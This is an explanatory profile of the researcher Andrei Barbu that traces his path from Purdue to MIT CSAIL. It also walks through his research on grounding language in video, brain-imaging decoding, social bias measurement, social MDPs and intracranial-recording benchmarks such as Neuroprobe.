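# Andrei Barbu: from a Purdue doctorate to research scientist at MIT CSAIL

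## Who is Andrei Barbu, and where has he worked?

Andrei Barbu is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how machines and people connect language with what they see. He earned his doctorate at Purdue University in 2013 under Jeffrey Mark Siskind, moved to MIT around that time, and became a research scientist there in Boris Katz's group. His papers cover computer vision, language processing, robotics and neuroscience. He has managed a summer school that trains young scientists to work across those fields.

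Grounding, a term that comes up constantly in his work, means tying the meaning of words to what someone sees, hears or does. In the lecture *From Language to Vision and Back Again*, Barbu (2014) described a concrete version, a function that takes a sentence and a video and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the sentence describes the video. To score "the person rode the skateboard leftward", a program has to find a person and a skateboard, follow both from frame to frame and check how they move in relation to each other. An object detector finds them by drawing boxes where it places objects in an image and giving each box a confidence score. Detectors make a lot of mistakes, and Barbu joked that people, apparently, are two parallel vertical lines.

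In 2019, Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a benchmark made up of photographs of household objects. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

### Waterloo and Purdue

Barbu first worked at Purdue as a visiting undergraduate. Siskind's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists him as a student from Waterloo, in Ontario, whom Siskind supervised in an undergraduate research program in the summer of 2006. Barbu earned his undergraduate degree at Waterloo, according to the Hariri Institute for Computing's *From Vision to Language and Back Again* (2017), the notice for a talk he gave at Boston University. The notice doesn't give the year or subject of the degree.

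Siskind had been working on grounding since his doctorate at MIT, which he finished in 1992 with a thesis on naive physics, the perception of events, word meaning and language acquisition. He joined Purdue in January 2002. From July 2010 he led a $3.6 million project in Mind's Eye, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the grant covered the last years of Barbu's doctorate. The project probably explains the odd home-made films in the 2014 lecture. Barbu said the Department of Defense had produced them to help catch terrorists.

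The Purdue group was small. Siskind's list of former students starts with two master's graduates from 2005, and Barbu is the first doctoral graduate on it. Three of the next four students to finish, Siddharth Narayanaswamy, Daniel Barrett and Haonan Yu, also co-authored work with him that continued to appear in journals until 2016.

Purdue awarded Barbu a PhD in electrical and computer engineering in fall 2013; Siskind gives the month as December. His dissertation, *Reasoning Across Language and Vision in Machines and Humans* (2013), combined work on robots, video and brain imaging. Siskind chaired the committee, and the other members were Robert Givan, Thomas Talavage and Anthony Cohn.

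### The move to MIT

Barbu most likely moved to MIT between late 2013 and September 2014. He may have moved slightly earlier, because doctoral students often leave before the university confers the degree. On 9 June 2014 he lectured at the first Brains, Minds and Machines summer school, which MIT researchers helped to run, but this doesn't establish that he worked at MIT, since visitors taught there too. *Abstracts of the 2014 Brains, Minds, and Machines Summer School* (Amir, Besold and colleagues, 2014), which he co-edited, shows that by 26 September he had an MIT email address and an affiliation with the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

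He started as a postdoctoral researcher, the usual temporary post after a PhD, and then became a research scientist. Siskind lists the two jobs in that order but gives no dates. Barbu was a research scientist by 13 July 2016, when he gave the lecture *Using language to understand vision and vision to understand language* at MIT under that title.

A research scientist at MIT holds a staff post, not a professorship. Siskind describes Barbu's as a "permanent soft-money position". Soft money is pay from research grants and contracts, so a post can be open-ended and still depend on the next award. The work overlaps a good deal with a professor's. Barbu helps guide doctoral students, and many of the MIT papers have a student as lead author and Barbu as one of the senior authors.

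### CSAIL, the InfoLab and CBMM

Barbu's name turns up under three MIT headings, and they are units of different kinds.

MIT formed CSAIL in 2003 by merging its Laboratory for Computer Science with its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Wikipedia's *MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* calls it the largest laboratory on campus by membership and scope of research. The InfoLab, a research group within CSAIL led by Katz, studies how people learn language, how language connects to visual perception, and how machines might use it to interact with people. The group's oldest asset is START, a natural-language system that Katz built. According to MIT CSAIL's *Infolab*, an undated information sheet, some of the group's technical ideas went into Watson, the IBM system that beat the *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. The sheet also lists Barbu as one of five research scientists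 under Katz.

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) is a research centre based at MIT that spans several institutions to study intelligence in brains and machines together. Its members keep their posts outside it. The National Science Foundation set it up with a five-year, $25 million award, which CBMM reported in September 2013, a few months before Barbu finished at Purdue.

Katz runs the InfoLab and helped to start CBMM. Barbu has belonged to both, with CSAIL as his home unit. As a computer scientist who works on language, he thus had regular contact with people who record from neurons or run experiments on infants. A later initiative, the MIT Quest for Intelligence, brought in more money and faculty. In September 2018 David Siegel pledged $10 million over five years through the Quest to support a CBMM project, according to MIT's report for 2018–2019.

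### Collaborators

Katz is Barbu's closest senior collaborator at MIT. Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School, studies vision and memory. Joshua Tenenbaum is an MIT cognitive scientist who builds computational models of how people reason about objects and other minds. Dan Gutfreund, a computer scientist at IBM, worked with the group on ObjectNet.

Most of Barbu's younger colleagues trained in the InfoLab. Candace Ross did her doctorate there, studying how machines might learn language from visual input and later the social biases of such systems. Yen-Ling Kuo, also a doctoral student in the group, worked on robots that follow spoken or written commands, and in November 2022 was about to start a faculty job at Virginia. David Mayo, a graduate student, worked with Barbu on ObjectNet and on measuring how hard images are for people. CSAIL's sheet lists Christopher Wang and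 Ravi Tejwani as research staff. Wang later led papers on recordings from inside the skull, and Tejwani led papers on mathematical models of social interaction. Ignacio Cases first came to the summer school as a student and by 2022 was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT.

### The summer school at Woods Hole

The Brains, Minds and Machines summer school takes place each year at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The first one ran from 29 May to 12 June 2014, and its 26 student authors wrote up twelve projects. In one project, Kevin Smith, Drew Walker, Tarek Besold and Tomer Ullman used a physics simulator to study a puzzle in developmental psychology, the kind of mixing that the school is for. Infants of five or six months show surprise when a small object knocks another farther than a large one does, yet they cannot judge weight until months later. The team removed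 density, friction and elasticity from the simulator, so that the force of a collision depended on size alone. The simulator still predicted that the bigger ball would send its target farther, so infants could have the right expectation without any notion of mass. Amir and colleagues present the result as a first step, and the team proposed a new experiment with infants to test it.

Barbu taught at the school repeatedly, and his lectures from 2015 (*Unit 5. Vision and Language*) and 2020 (*Language & Vision*) are online. Katz called him its manager when the two presented the school to an MIT audience in November 2022. Katz and Barbu (2022), in *CBMM Summer School*, described a three-week course for 35 people a year, mainly doctoral students, with some undergraduates and postdocs. Each student arrives as an expert in neuroscience, cognitive science or computer science and is supposed to leave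 able to hold a conversation in the other two. Teaching assistants, including Barbu, share meals and bicycle trips with the students and are in the lab at all hours. Katz thinks most of the learning happens there.

Barbu argues for the school on the grounds that scientists normally learn one narrow area and then go to equally narrow conferences, where an outsider may not follow the terminology. He thinks lectures on another field do not solve this. The students therefore spend most of the three weeks on a research project, often the beginning of a paper, so that they go home with the confidence to say "I can do this new thing in this new field". Many return, and a student may come back as a junior teaching assistant, then as a senior one with their own projects, and eventually as a professor who brings students along. Leyla Isik, who edited the 2014 abstracts with Barbu, was on the faculty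 at Johns Hopkins by 2022.

His main example was Ross. She came to MIT from Howard University for a summer, impressed the group and stayed for a doctorate on how children learn grammar by watching the world while adults talk. At the summer school she heard that children have bodies and run mental simulations of events, and she began to ask whether such simulations could make language learning more efficient. She returned some years later as a teaching assistant, watched students' models fail and wondered whether the failures had a pattern. This led to some of the first measurements of social bias in models that combine images and language, which occurs, for example, when a model mislabels a picture of a woman doctor as a nurse. By the time of the talk, Ross was a postdoctoral researcher at Meta working on fairness in language systems.

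Barbu estimated that over eight years the school had produced about 400 students and well over 100 papers related to their projects. The student figure is hard to reconcile with the class size, since 35 students a year for eight years makes 280. He may have included teaching assistants or rounded freely. The paper count is weak evidence that the training works, because the school picks some of the strongest applicants in the world, who would have published anyway. The school might plausibly change the subject they publish on, and Ross's path is better evidence of that than the totals, although Barbu himself said she was already working on language and perception before she attended. Barbu also used the talk to ask for resources. He wanted to keep the school free, reserve places for students from partner institutions that serve its diversity mission, let students return to MIT for a semester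 or two to finish their projects, and start workshops at the big conferences where newcomers could learn a neighbouring field from people who had made the same move.

The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Brains, Minds and Machines* course is scheduled for 7 to 28 August 2026. It still lasts three weeks and includes a compulsory project, with refresher classes in mathematics and neuroscience in the first week.

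### His present role

In January 2023, Siskind still listed Barbu as a research scientist at MIT. CBMM's staff page and MIT Corporate Relations' directory entry, both titled *Andrei Barbu*, give the same job title, and the directory entry places him in CSAIL. Neither page is dated.

Barbu may now have a smaller part in the summer school. He is not among the directors for 2026, who are Katz, Kreiman and Matthew Wilson of MIT, but this is weak evidence because his title in 2022 was manager. His absence from the timetable is more suggestive. Kuo, Mayo and Wang all have tutorials in the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Brains, Minds and Machines Summer Course 2025*, a schedule whose weekdays match August 2026 despite the year in its title. Several slots were still open when the organisers drew it up, and even if Barbu missed the course, that would not mean he had left MIT.

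## What did he do for his doctorate at Purdue?

For his doctorate, Barbu built programs that connect sentences with events in video, and then used brain scans to look for a similar connection in people. *Reasoning Across Language and Vision in Machines and Humans* covers robots that learn board games, sentences generated from video, a method that detects objects and recognises events at the same time, video search by sentence, and brain imaging. Most of the work relies on compositionality, the idea that a sentence gets its meaning from its words and the way they combine. Barbu suggested that people may find such tasks easy because they use this structure in both language and vision.

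### Siskind's work on verbs

In *Most Significant Work*, Siskind (2017) describes two methods he developed for recognising actions in video. One is based on force dynamics, meaning changes in how objects support, touch or hold one another. The other, which he published with Quaid Morris in 1996, is based on how the participants move relative to each other and uses mathematics from speech recognition. He also modelled how children might learn words by comparing the different situations in which they hear them.

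Siskind writes that this work preceded the rest of the field by at least ten years. He was promoting his own record, so his claims to have been first need independent support, but the publication dates show that the programme was well under way before Barbu arrived. Barbu's video papers mainly took up the 1996 approach.

### Robots that learned board games

In *Learning Physically-Instantiated Game Play Through Visual Observation* (2010), Barbu, Narayanaswamy and Siskind imagined three robots at a table. Two of them, the protagonist and the antagonist, know the rules of a game and play it. The third, the wannabe, watches and has to work out the rules well enough to join in. In practice, one custom-built robot with an arm and movable cameras played all three parts, and the researchers didn't give the rules to the program that played the wannabe. They wanted it to play legally, even if it played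 badly.

The robot learned six games: tic-tac-toe, hexapawn (three pawns a side on a 3×3 board) and four variants of hexapawn with different moves. It watched two players make random legal moves. With perfect play, every game of tic-tac-toe would have ended in a draw, and the robot would never have seen a win. After at least six games of tic-tac-toe, or ten of the others, the robot gave its record of board positions to Progol, a program that searches for general logical rules covering a set of examples. Progol produced readable rules for the starting position, the legal moves and the winning positions, which the robot could then use to play.

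The hardware worked well. Over 62 games the robot read the board about 2,000 times and made two mistakes, and people had to step in fewer than 20 times in about 2,000 attempts to pick up or put down a piece. The learning was less open-ended than the story of three robots suggests. Barbu and colleagues programmed by hand how an image maps onto a 3×3 board, and they told the wannabe after every move whether anyone had won. They also supplied background knowledge, such as the concept of a line and the rule that a square stays the same unless a move changes it. A learner that already has the concept of a line has much less to discover in tic-tac-toe, though they argued, fairly, that children know such things too.

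### From video to sentences

*Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2014), first presented in 2012, described a program that turns a short clip into a sentence such as "The upright person hit the big ball." Barbu and his colleagues started from a view common in linguistics, that a verb mainly describes how the participants move. To pick something up, a person moves towards an object at rest, and then the two move away together, whether the object is a ball or a cup. Many programs of the time ignored the participants and relied on incidental features of the footage, such as the blue of a swimming pool, which helped one program recognise diving.

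The program first used detectors for 25 kinds of object to draw boxes in each frame, and a tracker joined the boxes into tracks. Models of 48 verbs then picked the most likely action and identified which tracked object performed it and which was acted on. Finally, templates turned the result into a sentence from a vocabulary of 118 words, adding a colour word only when needed to tell two objects apart.

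Human judges checked the output for 749 test clips. The program's first-choice sentence was true of the clip 25.5% of the time and described a salient event 8.4% of the time. When the program produced three sentences, at least one was true for 49.4% of the clips. These scores are low, and the design made errors hard to repair because the verb models could not make the tracker search again after it had chosen the wrong box.

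*Simultaneous Object Detection, Tracking, and Event Recognition* (Barbu, Michaux and colleagues, 2012) presents a method in which recognising an event also helps a program detect and track the objects involved. The program can find a hammer partly because something in the video is moving like one, whereas people usually assume only that finding the hammer helps it recognise hammering. The paper supports the method with example frames, including some of a runner whom the ordinary tracker lost and the joint method followed. It gives no overall accuracy figure, so it makes a better case for the mathematics than for the size of the improvement.

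### How the sentence tracker works

The sentence tracker extends the joint method from one verb to a whole sentence. *Seeing What You're Told* (Siddharth, Barbu and Siskind, 2013) gives the full version.

The detector first proposes too many boxes on purpose, so that the right one is probably among them. A tracker then picks one box b per frame, looking for the sequence with the highest value of

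Σ f(bₜ) + Σ g(bₜ₋₁, bₜ)

where f is the detector's score for a box and g scores the consistency between one frame and the next. To compute g, the program estimates how the pixels inside the old box are moving, shifts the box accordingly and measures how far away the new box is. A bigger gap means a lower score. A weak detection can therefore win if it lies on a smooth path.

With five boxes per frame, a clip of 100 frames has 5¹⁰⁰ possible tracks, far too many to check. The Viterbi algorithm, from 1967, avoids this by moving forward one frame at a time. For each box, it keeps only the best track that ends there, because a worse track to the same box can never become the better one later. Each new frame then takes 25 comparisons.

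Each word is a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence moves through states that an observer cannot see directly. Each state makes some observations more likely than others, and each transition between states has its own probability. For "approached", the states could be "far apart and still", "getting closer" and "close together and still". The state score h(kₜ, bₜ) is the log probability of seeing box bₜ in state kₜ, and the transition score a(kₜ₋₁, kₜ) is the log probability of moving from state kₜ₋₁ to state kₜ.

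An ordinary program would fix the track first and then ask which states fit it. The sentence tracker picks the boxes and the states together, so as to maximise

Σ f(bₜ) + Σ g(bₜ₋₁, bₜ) + Σ h(kₜ, bₜ) + Σ a(kₜ₋₁, kₜ)

The Viterbi algorithm still finds the best answer, but at each frame it now compares pairs of one box and one word state.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a clip has two frames and the sentence is "The ball fell." In the first frame the detector finds only the ball. In the second it proposes both a round lamp, scored −0.2, and the real ball, blurred by motion and scored −0.9. The word "fell" has two states, "still" and "moving down", and has to end in "moving down".

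| Box chosen in frame 2 | f (both frames) | g | f + g | h (both frames) | a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −3.1 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Blurred ball | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.9 |

Without the sentence, the tracker would choose the lamp, because the detector scored it −0.6 and the blurred ball −1.4. But the lamp gets a very poor h because the pixels inside its box aren't moving down, so the tracker chooses the ball.

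The sentence can also bias the tracker towards things that aren't there. In the sentence experiments, the researchers wrote the word models by hand as strict rules, which score 0 when the boxes obey them and minus infinity when they don't. Any tracks the program returns will then fit the sentence, even if it linked poor detections to produce them, and the only sign of this is a low f + g.

In a longer sentence, several words can apply to the same track. "The person to the left of the chair approached the trash can" needs separate tracks for the person, the chair and the trash can. "Person", "to the left of" and "approached" all apply to the person's track, so the program has to find one track that satisfies all three. A parser works out which track fills which role, because "the person rode the horse" and "the horse rode the person" use the same words and the same two tracks but in different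 roles. The full score adds up f and g for every track, and h and a for every word.

The running time increases quickly because the program has to consider every combination of boxes and word states. For T frames, J boxes per frame, L participants, and W words with K states each, the running time is proportional to T(JᴸKᵂ)². With five boxes and one participant, there are 25 comparisons per frame. With four participants, there are 625 combinations of boxes and about 390,000 comparisons, and a single verb with three states multiplies the number of comparisons by nine. Siddharth and colleagues kept the time under a second by using at most five boxes and four participants, and by giving most words only one state.

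### One score, several tasks

This total is the kind of sentence-and-video score that Barbu described in his 2014 lecture. To recognise an event, the program checks whether the score passes a threshold. To retrieve a video, it looks for the one that scores best with a given sentence. To describe a video, it searches through sentences instead. In lecture slides from August 2015, Barbu added question answering. The program turns "Who put an object on top of the red car?" into a sentence with a gap and searches for the phrase that best fills it.

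Siddharth and colleagues tested these uses on 94 clips they filmed themselves, with 21 sentences. Many of the sentences came in pairs that differed by one word, such as "picked up" and "put down". In 21 of 24 suitable clips, the program followed the right objects for both sentences in a pair. For retrieval, they report that the top-ranked clip matched the sentence 94.68% of the time. That is 89 out of 94 and doesn't match any fraction of 21, so they may have counted clips instead of sentences.

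Recognition accuracy reached 86.88%, but a program that always answered "no" would probably have done well too, since a given clip shows only a few of the 21 sentences. Description is the harder test because the grammar allows more than 147 billion sentences even without repeated nesting. Longer sentences also tend to score lower, so the researchers needed a rule for when to stop adding words. Judges accepted 65% to 71% of the descriptions, depending on that rule. The tests used footage shot for the purpose and a vocabulary of 17 words and phrases.

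### Searching films by sentence

In *Saying What You're Looking For*, Barbu, Siddharth and Siskind (2013) tested video retrieval on Hollywood films, rather than footage shot for research. They cut ten films with horses in them, about 20 hours in total, into 37,187 overlapping three-second clips. They call the films westerns, although the list includes *Easy Rider* and *National Velvet*. They chose people and horses because these were relatively easy to detect with the methods of the time. The vocabulary had 15 words and phrases built from nine shared settings, such as how near counts as "close", and the program learned all nine from three positive and three negative clips.

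The team ran 141 queries, and a human judge checked the top ten clips for each. On average, 20.6% of the results were correct, rising to at most 40.0% when the program dropped low-scoring clips. For 74 of the queries, at least one result was correct. The paper doesn't report the accuracy expected by chance or estimate how many matching scenes the program missed.

The researchers compared the sentence tracker with a system they built to look for the objects and the verb separately. On three simple queries, the sentence tracker found 9, 1 and 4 correct clips in its top ten, while the other system found 0, 0 and 1. This is encouraging, but three queries are very few. The researchers left out "The horse rode the person", their example of why word order matters, because no film contained such a scene, but they tested "The person approached the horse" against "The horse approached the person".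 The two searches returned different clips, and half of the top six were correct for each.

### Reading actions from brain scans

In the last part of his dissertation, Barbu looked for compositionality in people. He used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds. For *The Compositional Nature of Verb and Argument Representations in the Human Brain* (2013), Barbu, Siddharth and colleagues showed volunteers clips in which one of four actors carried, folded or left a chair, a shirt or a tortilla. The side of the screen or the direction of movement also varied, which made 72 possible sentences, so a random guess would be right 1.4% of the time. Three people took part, and the researchers discarded one person's data because that person moved.

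For the other two, they report accuracies of 13.6% and 9.0% on whole sentences. They estimated these figures by multiplying the accuracies of separate classifiers for the actor, verb, object and direction or location, rather than by counting correctly decoded sentences. The more interesting test was whether the brain represents carrying a chair differently from "carry" plus "chair". If it did, a classifier trained on verb–object pairs should clearly beat two separate ones. The pair classifier was only slightly better, at 55.4% against 52.9% for one person and 41.0% against 39.7% for the other. This fits the idea that the brain combines separate parts, but the evidence is weak because the test covered only two people, three verbs and three objects.

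A larger study of verbs came out after Barbu's move to MIT. In *Seeing is Worse than Believing* (2014), Barbu, Barrett and colleagues scanned eight people while they watched clips of six actions: carry, dig, hold, pick up, put down and walk. The volunteers knew the six options and had to think of the right one. Each saw 48 pairs of clips in each of eight runs. The researchers trained a standard classifier on seven runs and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every run had been the test. They also gave the videos to seven action-recognition programs.

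The brain-scan classifier averaged 69.73% accuracy when trained and tested on the same person, compared with 16.67% for chance. Individual results ranged from 38% to 91%. When it was trained on other people's scans, its accuracy was 34.80%. The vision programs scored between 31.25% and 52.34%, and they often confused picking up with putting down. Barbu and colleagues suspected that these programs detected vertical movement but not the object or the order of events.

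The study shows that scans contain information about which action a person has just watched, and the cross-subject result suggests that some of this information takes a similar form in different brains. It doesn't show how people understand events. The classifier worked from the brain activity of volunteers who had already recognised the action, so its task was easier than that of the vision programs. It may also have detected the word people were thinking of rather than their perception of the action. The scanner took one image every two seconds, roughly the length of a clip, so it could not follow an action as it unfolded.

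Repeated clips also make the comparison between brain scans and vision programs less even than the researchers claim. Each clip appeared about four to six times over the eight runs, so the classifier could have learned the brain's response to a particular piece of footage. The researchers removed repeats from the vision programs' training data but not from the brain data, arguing that scans vary naturally from one viewing to the next.

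The seven vision methods date from 2007 to 2013, so their poor scores don't show how well current systems perform. The paper's explanation for those scores is more relevant today. The newer programs did no better than the older ones on these clips, and Barbu and colleagues suggested that the whole field had tuned its methods to a few familiar datasets. They recommended testing methods on data they had never processed. They did this at conference talks, where they filmed a new video on stage, sent it to a volunteer waiting in a scanner and showed the audience the classifier's output from the scan.

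## What has he worked on at MIT with Boris Katz's group?

Barbu's sentence tracker at Purdue needed a ready-made parser to work out who did what in a sentence. In Katz's group, he helped build a program that learns to parse from captioned videos. He has since worked on models of social behaviour and on brain recordings made inside the skull. On most of these papers his name comes last or close to it, where senior authors in this field tend to appear.

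### Learning to parse from captioned videos

A semantic parser turns a sentence into a logical form, a precise statement of what has to be true for the sentence to be true. Such parsers usually learn from sentences that experts have paired with the correct logical forms, a kind of help children never get. In *Grounding language acquisition by training semantic parsers using captioned videos*, Ross, Barbu and colleagues (2018) trained a parser using only short video clips and sentences describing them. Candace Ross led the work, and Barbu was second of five authors.

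One of their captions is "The woman walks by the table with a yellow cup." Its logical form requires three things, x, y and z, such that x is a woman, x is walking, x is near y, y is a table, x holds z, and z is a yellow cup. The parser builds such forms from a lexicon that gives each word a grammatical type and a piece of meaning. "Cup" is a noun and adds the condition that something is a cup. "Takes" combines with a noun phrase on either side and adds the condition that the first thing takes the second.

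During training, the parser generates many logical forms for a caption, and the sentence tracker scores how well each one fits the video clip. The program then adjusts the parser's weights to favour the forms that fit better, and tries out new lexicon entries. The trained parser takes only a sentence as input.

Learning from video is difficult because far too many statements are true of each clip. "There is an object" fits every clip, and an extra condition can never raise the tracker's score, so a parser that relied on the score alone would learn that most words mean nothing. It could also invent a new meaning for a word to suit each clip. To discourage both errors, Ross and her co-authors gave the parser two features, one counting words with empty meanings and the other counting new meanings for words already in the lexicon.

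The team filmed people carrying out 15 actions with 20 kinds of object, and balanced the clips so that the background and the actors provided no clues. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the captions. The final set had 401 videos and 1,200 captions, with 720 captions for training, 120 for tuning and 360 for testing. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the parser's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

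| What the parser learned from | Exact match | At most one condition wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logical forms | 0.846 | 0.939 |
| Captioned videos | 0.201 | 0.591 |
| Captioned videos, checking only which objects appear | 0.046 | 0.367 |
| Logical forms attached to the wrong sentences | 0.136 | 0.349 |

The last row is the researchers' estimate of chance. The video-trained parser beat it only narrowly on exact matches, so the case for the method depends on the looser measure. That measure is generous, because a single condition can express the whole action. For "She places the toy car down on the table", the parser got everything right except "put down", which it replaced with "in", and this counts as a near miss. The third row is better evidence for the method, because accuracy fell sharply when the program ignored actions and spatial relations. The parser was therefore learning from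 events as well as objects.

Barbu said in Robohub's *machines that learn language more like kids do* that with this approach "you don't need nearly as much data". The approach mostly saves annotation, since a parser trained on the same captions with correct logical forms did far better. Unlike a child, the learner also started with working object detectors, a list of possible conditions and 98 general patterns for how words behave. Some mistakes came from vision. Carrying a shirt and wearing one look almost the same to a program that detects only moving boxes, and everyone in the videos was wearing a shirt. Ross and colleagues planned to add a physical simulation so that the learner could generate scenes in which a condition fails, the idea Ross had encountered at the summer school.

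The group used some of the same methods in robots. In *Temporal Grounding Graphs for Language Understanding with Accrued Visual-Linguistic Context* (2018), led by Rohan Paul with Barbu second of five authors, a robot followed spoken-style instructions. It used Katz's START system to parse them and a sentence tracker trained on 15 captioned four-second clips.

### Does a picture correct a stereotype?

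A system shown an image of a woman working as a doctor doesn't need to guess the doctor's gender. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2021) tested whether models that process an image and a caption together use this visual information. They tested four models from 2019: ViLBERT, VisualBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT.

Their method extends an older test for embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Embeddings of related words tend to point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as career words and family words, the test computes

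s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

A positive s means w lies closer to the career words. The researchers compute s for a group of men's names and a group of women's names, subtract one group's average from the other's, and divide by the standard deviation of s across all the names. Zero means no bias, and 1 means the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart.

In the new version, each career or family word comes with a picture. The team gathered 10,228 images, mostly from Google Images. They had first tried two standard collections of captioned photographs, but these had too little variety in gender and race for more than two of the 13 tests.

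The first experiment used pictures of both groups for every word, and all four models showed bias, apparently more than text-only models did. The second compared women's names only with pictures of women in each role, and men's names only with pictures of men. If the models relied on the pictures, the bias should have disappeared. Ross and colleagues concluded that it weakened somewhat but mostly remained. Their summary of the Google Images results shows even less sign of weakening, with 83 statistically significant biases in the first experiment and 84 in the second, out of about 155 measurements each.

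For ViLBERT's word embeddings, the score linking gender with occupation fell from 0.86 to 0.05, while the score linking gender with career or family rose from 1.04 to 1.09. So a picture can nearly remove one bias and barely change another, and the study doesn't explain why. A third experiment hid either the relevant words or the people in the pictures. Both words and images contributed to the bias, and words generally contributed more. The models are old and small by today's standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the test works on any model whose embeddings a researcher can read.

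### Social MDPs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Solving the MDP means finding the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total reward.

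An ordinary MDP can describe a robot that wants to reach a tree, but it has no natural place for wanting another robot to reach the tree. Ravi Tejwani and Yen-Ling Kuo led the paper that added one, *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (2021), with Barbu last of five authors. In simplified notation, the reward of agent i in the presence of agent j is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + χ · R̃ⱼ − c

Here rᵢ is the reward for the agent's own physical goal, c is the cost of the action, and R̃ⱼ is the agent's estimate of the other agent's reward. The number χ sets the social attitude. When χ is positive, the agent gains if the other does well and will tend to help, whereas a negative χ will tend to make it hinder.

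Suppose robot B's goal is to water a tree. Alone, it would do this slowly and get a reward of 3. It would get 8 if robot A helped and 0 if A blocked the path. Robot A could instead pursue its own goal for a reward of 2, and any action it takes reduces its reward by 1. These invented numbers illustrate how a single parameter changes A's best choice.

| What robot A does | χ = 0 | χ = 1 | χ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
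| Pursues its own goal | **1** | 4 | −2 |
| Helps B | −1 | **7** | −9 |
| Blocks B | −1 | −1 | **−1** |

Robot A can't see B's reward, so it must infer B's goal from B's movements. If B is also social, its reward depends on its estimate of A's reward, which depends on A's estimate of B's, and so on. Tejwani and his co-authors stop this regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent has only physical goals. A level-1 agent has social goals but assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes that the others are at level 1. When B is trying to help, a level-1 agent will look for a physical goal to explain B's behaviour, while a level-2 agent can recognise it as help.

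To compare the model with people, the researchers showed twelve volunteers clips of simulated robots moving around a grid and asked them to judge each robot's goals for itself and for the other robot. The model's estimates matched theirs in most cases. The sample was small, and a grid with two robots leaves out most of what makes social interaction hard to interpret, such as talk and deception. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2022), again led by Tejwani with Barbu as last author, the group let the social term be a more general function of the other agent's reward, so the model could cover cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange.

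### Recordings from inside the skull

The brain scanner that Barbu used at Purdue was too slow to track brain activity during a sentence, but electrodes inside the skull are fast enough. Surgeons implant them in some epilepsy patients to find where seizures start, and these patients can volunteer for experiments while in hospital. The signals are hard to use because labelled data is scarce and electrode positions differ between patients.

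BrainBERT, from 2023, deals with the shortage of labels. Christopher Wang was its lead author and Barbu the last of seven. The method turns the signal from one electrode into a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. It hides parts of the grid, and a neural network learns to fill them in from what remains. This requires no labels, because the hidden values are the correct answers. The part of the model that fills in the grid is used only for this training, according to *BrainBERT*, the page for the Braindecode software library's copy of the model. Researchers then use the network's internal description of the signal as input to a simple classifier.

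Wang also led the Brain Treebank (2024), with Barbu last of 13 authors. It contains 43 hours of electrode recordings from ten patients who watched 26 Hollywood films between them. *BaRISTA* (2025), which describes a later model trained on these data, gives the sampling rate as 2,048 measurements per second. The dataset aligns the recordings with 223,068 spoken words in 38,572 sentences, each with a dependency parse, a tree showing which word each word depends on. Watching films is closer to ordinary listening than hearing isolated words in a laboratory, but the patients were aged 4 to 19 and had epilepsy, and doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons.

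BrainBERT describes one electrode at a time. Population Transformer, led by Geeling Chau of Caltech with Barbu last of eight authors, combines these descriptions with each electrode's position in the brain and learns how activity at different places is related. Its training tasks include predicting whether two groups of electrodes recorded consecutive moments and identifying electrodes whose activity comes from a different time. It accepts any number of electrodes in any arrangement, so the same model can be used on different patients.

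David Mayo led a more sceptical project, *BrainBits* (2024), with Barbu again the last author. Some programs use brain scans to reconstruct the picture or text that a person has just taken in. A modern image generator can produce a convincing beach from very little information, so a good picture may reflect the generator more than the brain data. Mayo and his co-authors compressed the brain data into a short list of numbers before passing it to the reconstruction program, and varied the length of the list. If a method depends on rich brain data, its output should keep improving as the list gets longer. They found that surprisingly little information produced results close to those from the full data. They asked researchers to report how performance changes with the length of the list, along with the score that a method gets with no useful brain signal and the best score that its generator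 could reach.

### Neuroprobe

By 2025 several groups had built general-purpose models of intracranial recordings and tested each in a different way. *Neuroprobe* (2025) turned the Brain Treebank into a common test for these models. Andrii Zahorodnii, Wang and Bennett Stankovits are joint first authors, and Barbu is third from last, before Katz and the MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete.

The benchmark has 15 tasks, each with two possible answers. Most give a program one second of brain activity from the moment a word begins. Four tasks concern the picture, covering its brightness, whether a face is visible, and two measures of movement. Three concern the sound's volume, its pitch, and how much the volume has just changed. The other eight are about language. They include whether anyone is speaking, whether a sentence is starting, whether a word is a noun or a verb, and how unexpected a word is,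 as measured with the language model GPT-2. For quantities such as volume, the benchmark uses only the highest and lowest quarters of the data.

Programs can cheat without anyone intending it. Brain activity and film scenes both change slowly, so a program that has trained on one second can often recognise the next. *CORTEG* (2026) warns that random splits of the Brain Treebank can leak information in this way, and the main evaluation in *BaRISTA* assigned three-second segments to training and test sets at random. Neuroprobe uses three stricter arrangements:

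- **Within-session:** the program trains on one continuous half of a film and takes the test on the other half.
- **Cross-session:** it trains on one film and takes the test on another film that the same patient watched.
- **Cross-subject:** it trains on one patient watching *Guardians of the Galaxy 2* and takes the test on other patients watching other films.

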